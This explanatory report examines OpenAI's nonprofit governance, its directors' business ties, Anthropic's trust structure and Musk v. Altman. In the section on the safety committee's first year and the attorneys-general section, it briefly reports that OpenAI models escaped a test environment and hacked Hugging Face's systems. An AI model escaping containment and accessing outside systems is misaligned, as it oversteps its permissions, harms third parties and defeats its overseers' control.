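| Consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 / 6 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Keep the safety committee at the Foundation, with a contractual right to approve the Group's safety actions | 9 / 7 | Presumed compliant |
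| Keep the committee's chair off the Group's board, but let him observe its meetings | 10 / 8 | Presumed compliant |
| Let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release | 11 / 9 | Compliant |
| Continue reducing risks to teenagers and others | 12 / 10 | Partially compliant |
| Give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | 13 / 11 | Potentially noncompliant |
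| Have a second director serve only the Foundation within a year | 14 / 12 | To be determined |
| Have a majority of independent directors at the Group | 15 / 13 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Adopt conflict-of-interest policies, and have only independent directors on three Group committees | 16 / 14 | Uncertain |
| Publish a yearly report on progress towards the mission | 17 / 15 | To be determined |
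| Meet officials regularly | 18 / 16 | Presumed compliant |
| Give 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 / 17 | Presumed compliant |
| Pay for experts whom officials hire to review those changes | 20 / 18 | Not graded |
| Train directors who serve on both boards in their duties every year | 21 / 19 | Presumed compliant |

The safety committee can halt a release even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. But the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to that authority.

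Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior Group executives must be available every quarter. The 21-day notice period begins only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. It gives officials time to object or go to court before a change takes effect, but it does not give them a veto.

No clause requires leaders to disclose their investments, sell them or withdraw from decisions that affect them. The closest is paragraph 16 of California's agreement, which requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but leaves their content to OpenAI. The same paragraph keeps Altman off the Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees because he is an employee. Paragraph 15 bars independent directors from having any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the Group's board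 decides whether they meet that test.

California promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had omitted no facts material to the review. It is unclear what OpenAI told officials about its leaders' outside investments, many of which became public only at the trial seven months later. If the investments were material and OpenAI omitted them, California could argue that its promise no longer holds.

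### The first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and his testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can delay a product. It is unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after the 2025 agreements.

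On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

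Not For Private Gain treated the incident as a possible breach of the mission-only rule. The incident is good evidence of poor judgment at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that directors put profit ahead of safety, because they may not have known about the early warnings. It is also unclear whether anyone told the safety committee. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company kept some training and testing on hold until they met stricter security standards.

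The critics also doubted that part-time directors could supervise such a company without dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had not appointed a chief executive by September. Its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the for-profit business "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role. If he meant that the business supervises its own safety, that would be hard to reconcile with the agreements.

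On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He attends the Group's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation did not say whether he still holds equity from his time at OpenAI.

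His appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only the Foundation. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as at least two directors without seats on the Group's board. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. Read literally, this required someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 to give up a Group seat. OpenAI had also said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Instead, the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine when two business executives joined both boards in July.

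*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The Foundation says that the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance, and that it benefits from people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano fits that description but has one of eleven votes.

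*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain graded the mission clause "compliant". Both critics' assessments could be correct, because the agreement preserved the mission only as worded in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation in October 2025. OpenAI could have dropped the word "safely" elsewhere, or earlier, without breaking the agreement.

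### The directors' own business ties

Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people on the Foundation's board before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sit on the Group's board.

| Director | Business tie | What it could lead the director to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Over $2 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI | Contracts with those companies |
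| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models | Early access to new models and low prices |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, a major customer through its Poe service; has shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | Low prices for models; large chip orders |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Heavy spending on computing power |
| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer | Low prices |
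| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer | Low prices |

Only three of the Group's nine directors are independent if these ties disqualify a director, but eight are if only employment does. Vince's tie is probably the weakest, because the price of AI software matters little to a bank of BNY's size. Taylor's could matter more if the board had to decide whether to delay a model that Sierra needed for its products.

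*OpenAI Report Card* calls OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders have stakes "a pattern of self-dealing". One of its examples is the Cerebras contract, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California agreement. D'Angelo's shares make him a third person with a stake, alongside Altman and Greg Brockman. But the accusation depends on whether the board knew about these stakes and who voted on the contract, and the trial ended without a finding on either.

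### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, more clearly separates its board from the people who oversee its mission. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees, originally planned as five, who hold a special Class T share. Anthropic gave them the right to elect more directors as the company passed certain dates and funding milestones, and they can now elect a majority of the board.

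Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined them in October 2026. Anthropic says trustees are paid, but may not hold its shares and do not receive any of its profits. The trust therefore gains nothing when the share price rises, whereas OpenAI's Foundation gains billions.

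The trust discloses less than the Foundation does. Its governing agreement is private, and it has no duty to make public filings, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque but reported that it can block some company decisions.

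More details emerged on 26 October, when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in preparation for selling shares to the public. The filing describes five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, summarised their voting rights:

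- Class A, for the public, carries one vote per share.
- Class N, mainly for strategic partners, carries no votes, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name.
- Class T lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors.
- Class F gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.
- Class E gives employees a vote on certain protections.

The founders' 50.1% share normally lets them choose who fills the board seats that the trust does not control, and selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce that share. The filing also says the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, can halt a model's release through its safety committee.

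Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's ability to restrain the founders therefore depends partly on the employees, many of whom have a financial interest in the company's growth. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them remain, and the trust to take over after that.

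Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general would not allow Altman to hold the equivalent position.

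Anthropic's founders own stakes in the business and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Brockman likewise owns a stake in OpenAI's business. Anthropic's public filing must describe significant deals with its leaders and their firms, but OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential.

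## Who can enforce the duties

If someone who governs OpenAI's charity broke a duty, six groups with very different powers could respond: fellow directors, state attorneys general, the IRS, the SEC, Congress and donors.

| Who can act | Power to remove a leader | Power to recover money |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow directors | Yes, by a vote | Yes, by having the charity sue |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Yes, through a court | Yes, for the charity |
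| IRS | No | Taxes for the government, with a much higher tax on insiders who fail to repay the charity |
| SEC | A court can bar someone from leading a public company | Fines and illegal profits, which may go to investors |
| Congress | No | No |
| A donor with the right to sue | Possibly, through a court | Usually for the charity, not the donor |

### Fellow directors

Directors can act faster than anyone else because they can order an investigation, reject a deal or dismiss an officer without going to court. But they usually need a majority, and Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he had the votes.

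In California, a single director can also sue a colleague for self-dealing or breach of charitable trust, though it is uncertain how far these rules apply to a Delaware nonprofit such as OpenAI's. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has sued can continue the case after losing their board seat. Otherwise, a board could end a lawsuit by declining to re-elect the director who brought it.

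A former director cannot start such a case, so the judge dismissed the self-dealing claim that Musk and Zilis brought on the charity's behalf.

### State attorneys general

California's attorney general can demand a charity's records, ask a court to cancel a deal or remove a director, and recover money for the charity. The office generally has ten years to sue over charitable assets, whereas Musk had three years for his main claim. If OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets to its for-profit business was unfair to the charity, California could probably sue until 2029. The state was not a party to Musk's case, so his defeat would not prevent it from suing.

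Attorneys general often negotiate instead of suing, as California and Delaware did in 2025 when they attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization. A settlement can change an organisation's rules without years in court, but it usually leaves open whether anyone did wrong. Attorneys general also have many other responsibilities, and a donor generally cannot force them to bring a case. In 1964 the California Supreme Court allowed some people other than the attorney general to enforce charitable trusts, partly because relying on that office alone was impractical, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its January 2026 order.

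Neither California nor Delaware has announced a case over Altman's or Brockman's personal finances. Two multistate inquiries into OpenAI concern other matters. Several states subpoenaed the company in June 2026 about ChatGPT users' safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that in August, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve records about an AI agent that had allegedly escaped a test and hacked outside systems.

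### The tax authority

The IRS can audit a charity, tax insiders who received excess benefits, and revoke the charity's tax exemption. Revocation would punish the charity for its leaders' conduct, so the tax on insiders is usually the better remedy.

The IRS normally has three years after a charity files its return to impose that tax, or six if the return did not adequately disclose the deal. OpenAI's 2019 return was due by mid-November 2020, even with an extension. If Brockman received an excessive share grant in 2019, the IRS has probably run out of time to tax it, unless someone filed a fraudulent return.

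The IRS audits well under 1% of charities' returns each year. It must also keep tax investigations confidential, so the public might never learn that it had examined OpenAI and found nothing wrong.

### The securities regulator and Congress

The SEC protects investors rather than charities. It can question a company about a draft registration statement and sue it for misleading investors. It generally cannot stop a company from doing business with its chief executive's other firms if the company properly discloses those dealings.

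On 12 May 2026 the attorneys general of ten states, led by Montana, sent the SEC a letter asking it to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. No court had found that Altman engaged in self-dealing. Neither California nor Delaware signed the letter.

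The ten states were worried about their employees' pensions. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that state pension schemes could become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares if the company goes public and widely held investment funds add it. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose its executives' transactions and conflicts of interest before that happened. They also asked for more details about Altman's 2023 dismissal, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. The same article said the SEC had been bringing fewer enforcement cases under its chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC has not announced any action over the finances of OpenAI's leaders.

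A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that ordinary investors, rather than Altman or the Foundation's directors, would bear the cost if a court enforced the charity's rights after OpenAI went public. That would also give a judge a reason to hesitate before undoing the restructuring, because many shareholders would have had no part in it.

Congress can investigate and change the law, but it cannot punish a director for disloyalty. In its letter to Altman of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee said its findings would inform possible legislation on conflicts of interest and audits. It asked OpenAI to provide the following by 22 May:

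- a briefing from a senior lawyer or other officer on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest
- all documents and communications since 2015 about the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts
- all documents and communications since 2015 about its past and present conflict policies for directors and officers

The committee did not ask for a list of the leaders' investments, but the audit committee's messages could show which ones they had disclosed. Those messages may contain little about 2017, because OpenAI set up the audit committee only after Altman's return. Records about older conflict policies would be more useful for 2017.

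The letter was a request, not a subpoena. Neither OpenAI nor the committee appears to have published a reply. House investigations lapse when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the new committee would then have to decide whether to continue this investigation.

### Why donors usually cannot sue

Donors to a charity normally give up control of the money. The directors owe their duties to the charity, so a donor who objects to a change in what it does generally has no more right to sue than anyone else. If every donor could sue, a charity might have to defend the same decision many times, using money meant for its work.

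Suppose someone gives $10,000 to a charity that runs music lessons, and the charity later switches to sports camps. If the donor placed no restriction on the gift, usually only the attorney general or someone inside the charity could challenge the change. The donor would have a much better chance of being able to challenge it if the charity had agreed to spend the money on violins.

California's main exception comes from *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which some trustees of a medical college sued to stop the other trustees from changing what the college taught. The California Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. The court was mainly worried about lawsuits from the general public, and it suggested that donors who had directed how the charity should use their gifts also had an interest.

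A California appeals court applied this exception to a donor in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms. The court let the donor sue over its allegation that UCLA had failed to appoint a qualified person.

Musk also relied on a change in the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. Under the 1959 edition, a person who creates a charitable trust, called the settlor, could not sue to enforce it without a special interest. The current edition lists settlors among those who can sue. OpenAI argued that California had not adopted the change, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the state's courts regularly follow the current edition. She ruled that Musk could sue both as a settlor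 and because he had a special interest.

Her ruling takes donors' rights further than the UCLA case did. The UCLA donor had set out its conditions in a contract, while Musk argued that his came from emails and discussions. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him.

The way Musk gave his money raised another difficulty. He first donated through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts at institutions such as Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns the money and does not have to follow the recommendation.

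OpenAI said that Musk had therefore lost any legal interest in the gifts. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's lawsuit over the fund's fees. The judge distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that received his money, not the fund that passed it on. No one had identified any intermediary that had refused to pass his money to OpenAI. She also warned that siding with OpenAI would make many other charitable trusts harder to enforce.

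Other courts do not have to follow her ruling, so another donor could make the same argument and lose.

### How Musk v. Altman reached a jury

Musk sued on 5 August 2024. By that November he was making 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2025 the judge divided the case into two phases, leaving competition law and several other matters for the second.

OpenAI asked the judge to decide the remaining first-phase claims without a trial, and she refused on 15 January 2026. At that stage a judge must interpret disputed evidence in favour of the party resisting the request, so she found only that Musk's claims deserved a trial and did not decide whether they were true. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" after the ruling.

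To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose and that the defendants had departed from it. To prove unjust enrichment, his other main claim, he had to show that they had benefited at his expense and that it would be unjust for them to keep the benefit. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach of trust.

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 24 April, three days before the trial began. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that he reasonably believed Altman's and Brockman's assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That would have been difficult, because he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". But he kept donating until 2020, which was some evidence that the assurances had persuaded him. After he dropped the claims, the jurors no longer had to decide whether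 the two men had lied to get his money.

Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also wanted Altman off the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge planned to decide on remedies herself in a separate part of the trial.

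OpenAI had three main defences.

OpenAI argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that their purpose was too general to create a trust. Musk's lawyers pointed to messages from 2015, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes. Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". A few weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. These messages are good evidence that OpenAI's structure mattered to Musk, but weaker evidence that the two men agreed OpenAI could never have a for-profit subsidiary.

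OpenAI said Musk had missed the deadlines for suing. It also relied on laches, a rule that can defeat a claim if the plaintiff delays unreasonably and the delay harms the defendant.

Under the doctrine of unclean hands, a court can refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the matter at issue. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff to build a competitor. The defendants also argued that he had done the same things he was criticising, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He had, for instance, proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. With the jury out of the room, the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company himself.

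### When the clock starts

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period normally starts once a wrong has caused harm, but under California's discovery rule, it starts later if the plaintiff could not reasonably have known about the wrong.

Suspicion can be enough to start the limitations period. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, Musk could delay the start only while he had not discovered the harm, knew of no facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

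According to The American Bazaar, Musk's claim for breach of trust was late if its limitations period began before 5 August 2021, and his claim for unjust enrichment was late if its period began before 5 August 2022. The January order is the source for the main events.

| Date | What Musk knew, wrote or received |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | He told the other founders he might be "a fool" who was funding their startup |
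| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit company |
| March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft of the announcement; Musk later asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion |
| September 2020 | He made his last payment, and wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
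| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk says made him realise what had happened |

Musk said he changed his mind in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this timing convenient, given his earlier emails and tweets.

Musk's best argument was that OpenAI had given him incomplete information. In his March 2019 message, Altman wrote that investors understood that they "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit caps were, or had told him that the nonprofit had moved substantially all its assets to the new company. OpenAI's public announcement gave the 100-fold cap for the first investors, so Musk could have learned about that cap. The transfer of assets would have been harder for an outsider to discover.

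The discovery rule gives leaders a selfish reason to disclose their interests, because hiding them may give the charity longer to sue. Suppose a director owns part of a supplier and persuades the charity to overpay it in 2020. If the board learned the facts that year, a three-year limit would normally expire in 2023. If the director hid the stake and a journalist uncovered it in 2026, the charity might be able to sue until 2029.

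Partial disclosure can also protect a leader. If it gives someone reason to be suspicious, the time limit for suing may start to run while important details are still hidden. Directors and attorneys general can then demand records, but a donor may have to sue on thin evidence or miss the deadline.

If OpenAI's board first learned of one of Altman's investments at the trial, it might still have time to sue over a related deal, depending on what the directors had known earlier.

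### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both of Musk's main claims were too late. The verdict form then required them to skip the remaining questions, according to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. They therefore did not decide:

- whether Musk had proved a breach of charitable trust
- whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves
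- whether Microsoft had helped with a breach
- whether Musk's delay or his own conduct should defeat his claims under the doctrines of laches and unclean hands

Some reports attributed more to the jury than the verdict form shows. Law360 wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI and its executives. The jurors never reached the claim against Microsoft, which the judge dismissed along with the others, but the Daily Journal wrote that they had found for Microsoft on limitation grounds.

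FindLaw reported that the jury concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but OpenAI's parent was still a nonprofit. The jurors also did not have to find that Musk actually knew of a breach. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) explained that it was enough that he should have known with reasonable diligence.

The jury rejected Musk's account of when he could have discovered the alleged wrong, but did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had behaved properly. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "a substantive one". Savitt's description has some merit, because the jurors heard three weeks of evidence before rejecting Musk's account.

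Even a complete verdict might not have settled the questions about the two men's private finances. The judge had dismissed the self-dealing claim in 2025. At the trial, their investments and Brockman's stake in the family office were evidence about their motives and honesty. The jurors could have found a breach of charitable trust without deciding whether either man had properly disclosed those interests to the board.

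The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted the verdict, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and immediately dismissed the claims. She said a short written ruling would follow.

### Musk's planned appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. It is unclear whether he has done so, or whether the judge has entered a final judgment. The second-phase claims could delay an appeal, because a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court resolves the whole case, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on part of it. In July 2026, Musk's company xAI appealed to the same court in a separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

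Goldman reported that the judge expected Musk to have difficulty on appeal because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's factual findings, but they review legal questions afresh. Musk could argue, for example, that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment, so the time limit could not have started running earlier.

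OpenAI could respond by arguing again that Musk, as a donor, had no right to sue. If the Ninth Circuit decided that question in a published opinion, federal trial courts in California would generally have to follow the decision unless California state courts ruled otherwise.

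## Whether leaders' financial ties change what an organisation does

Determining whether Altman's or Brockman's financial ties changed OpenAI's decisions means working out what OpenAI would have done without those ties. Even a finding that either man had breached a duty would not have answered that question.

### Personal gain and the mission

Leaders' wealth could affect their decisions even if no one is corrupt. Running an AI lab involves many decisions on thin evidence, such as whether a model has had enough testing. Leaders whose fortunes grow with the company may find the case for moving faster more convincing than they otherwise would. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost Brockman about $300 million, while a director without shares would lose nothing. A slight bias that always favours growth may not matter in one decision, but it adds up over hundreds.

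Directors who know about a leader's financial interest can allow for it by seeking a second opinion or keeping the leader out of a vote. If the interest is hidden, they have no reason to do either. The leader may also control what information reaches them, so they could be relying on biased advice and a biased selection of facts.

The case for allowing such ties is that they help a lab get the staff, money and expertise it needs. Leading researchers can get valuable shares elsewhere, and investors who put in billions usually want managers to gain when they do. People who understand chips or energy have often invested in those industries, and a board without them might struggle to judge a $20 billion computing contract. A lab that fell behind for lack of staff or money would have less influence over how AI develops. On this view, shares and outside experience help the lab pursue its mission,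 provided that leaders disclose their interests and withdraw from decisions where necessary.

Both arguments support disclosure, but they differ on how much it can achieve. A board can exclude one leader from a vote on one supplier, but not every shareholder from every decision that affects growth.

Low pay may not guarantee candour either. In an experiment described by UT Austin (2020), online participants chose between managing a nonprofit and another job, and the researchers randomly varied which job paid more. Better-paid nonprofit jobs attracted mostly self-focused people, who justified misreporting by its effect on themselves. Other participants justified it by the income they had given up. The experiment used a small simulated job, so its evidence is limited.

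### What studies of charities have found

Nonprofits often do business with their own directors. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed more than 5,100 US nonprofits in 2005. *Financial Transactions with Your Board* (Ostrower, 2008) reports that 21% had bought or rented something from a director or a director's company in the previous two years. The share was 45% among nonprofits that spent more than $40 million a year.

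Of the nonprofits with such dealings, 74% said they had paid the market price, 51% said they had paid less and under 2% said they had paid more. The figures overlap because some nonprofits had made several deals. They are also self-reported, and few managers would volunteer that they had overpaid a board member. Three-quarters of the nonprofits that reported no dealings did not require directors to disclose their interests in suppliers, so some may have had dealings they did not know about.

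The largest nonprofits in the survey had the best written rules. Among those that did business with their directors, 97% had a written conflict policy and 96% required disclosure. But only 66% said that other board members had reviewed the deals beforehand, compared with 90% of the smallest nonprofits. OpenAI also has a conflict policy and a yearly disclosure form, but the survey results show that such rules don't prove directors reviewed a particular deal beforehand.

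Other researchers have looked for links between such rules and theft. Since 2008, charities have had to use Form 990 to report any significant "asset diversion", meaning theft or unauthorised use of their property. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2017) matched 764 reports of diversions with 764 returns that reported none, from charities of similar size in the same field and year.

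| Practice | Charities that reported a diversion | Matched charities |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 52% | 67% |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% |
| Board received Form 990 before filing | 73% | 80% |
| No family or business relationships among leaders | 77% | 81% |

When Harris and colleagues analysed all the practices together, audits, conflict policies and board review of Form 990 were still associated with fewer diversions, but the link between diversions and relationships among leaders was no longer statistically clear. They report that an audit was associated with a 35% lower likelihood of diversion, but this figure is a regression coefficient read as a percentage. Converted properly, the coefficient means about 30% lower odds with an audit, and the one for a conflict policy means about 18% lower odds.

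The researchers did not claim that the policies prevented theft, since a well-run charity may both adopt good policies and hire honest staff. The study also provides little evidence about biased judgement, because a board-approved contract is not normally a diversion, even if a director profits from it. Altman's gift to Brockman was not a diversion either.

Boland, Harris and Neely, in *Nonprofit Governance*, found that charities reporting family or business relationships among directors spent less on management, held less excess cash, received more contributions and had better financial reporting. This may be because directors who know one another work together well. But the study could count only the relationships that charities reported, and a charity that looks for such ties and discloses them is probably better run than one that doesn't. The results are therefore less reassuring about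 undisclosed ties.

Outside connections also appear to help charities raise money. Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, studied 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive to their boards after at least two years without one. They compared these with similar nonprofits that appointed other kinds of directors. Contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group, and the average pay of the top five employees rose by nearly 5%.

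The nonprofits with new executives were also about 16 percentage points more likely to change their mission statements. Most changes were small, and the average statement remained 96–97% similar to the old one on the researchers' measure. The share of spending on programmes did not clearly change. These results support the argument for outside experience, although a charity that is about to expand may be more likely to recruit an executive.

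The strongest evidence that a director's business ties can change a charity's conduct comes from a study of lobbying. Changhyun Ahn, Joel Houston and Sehoon Kim collected data on more than 400 charities and 1,000 companies, according to the University of Florida's *Charities spend big to defend their board’s corporate agendas, new study reveals*. After a corporate director joined, a charity's lobbying spending rose by about 14%. The charity also became much more likely to lobby on bills that affected the director's company, even when the bills had nothing to do with the charity's own work.

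Kim thinks the charities hoped for donations in return. The arrangements were legal, and nobody had to take money from the charity. The study covered only charities that already lobbied, and lobbying is a small part of what most of them do. Although OpenAI does not depend on its directors for gifts, it depends on other companies for chips, power and capital, so similar exchanges are possible.

The charities in these studies did not control businesses worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The research gives good reasons to check for conflicts at OpenAI, but it can't be used to estimate how much a $30 billion stake affects someone's judgement.

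### Companies that foundations own

Several of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, are closer to OpenAI in structure because foundations control them. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in 2004 and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than others. In later research, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

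These results count against the idea that a company needs owners who profit personally. They are weaker evidence about whether it needs to give its staff shares, since a foundation-owned company can still do that. Many of the Danish companies were also established businesses that could grow from their own profits. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had taken on about $1.4 trillion in financial obligations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

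Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by sharing fewer directors with it. The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company have almost all the same directors.

All this research measures business success. That is a reasonable test for Carlsberg, whose foundation uses its income to support science and the arts. It works poorly for OpenAI because OpenAI's mission concerns the effects of the product itself, and the company could be profitable and still fail to ensure that AI benefits humanity.

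### The mission on OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI describes its mission on Form 990 every year. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the wording on each return.

| Return for | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the line about working with a larger community and sharing plans |
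| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Says OpenAI itself will develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement in its 2024 return. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included the word, but only those for 2022 and 2023 did. Older statements mentioned "safe" AI, so the 2024 statement is the first with no reference to safety. It is also the first to leave out that OpenAI is free from the need for a financial return.

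OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already used almost the same words as the shorter sentence. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI still wrote about building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described its new safety committee. The wording matters because, as Willison notes, the IRS can use the mission statement to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption. But the deletion alone is weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

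Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the missing word and pointed out that the change came as OpenAI was becoming a business more focused on profit (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The timing supports him, since Altman signed the return less than three weeks after OpenAI removed the profit caps to attract investors.

Given the timing, the need for capital is a better explanation of the 2024 wording than leaders' personal finances. Brockman had his shares by 2019, yet OpenAI kept the line about financial return for several more years and added "safely" in 2022. However, the restructuring also benefited Brockman and other shareholders.

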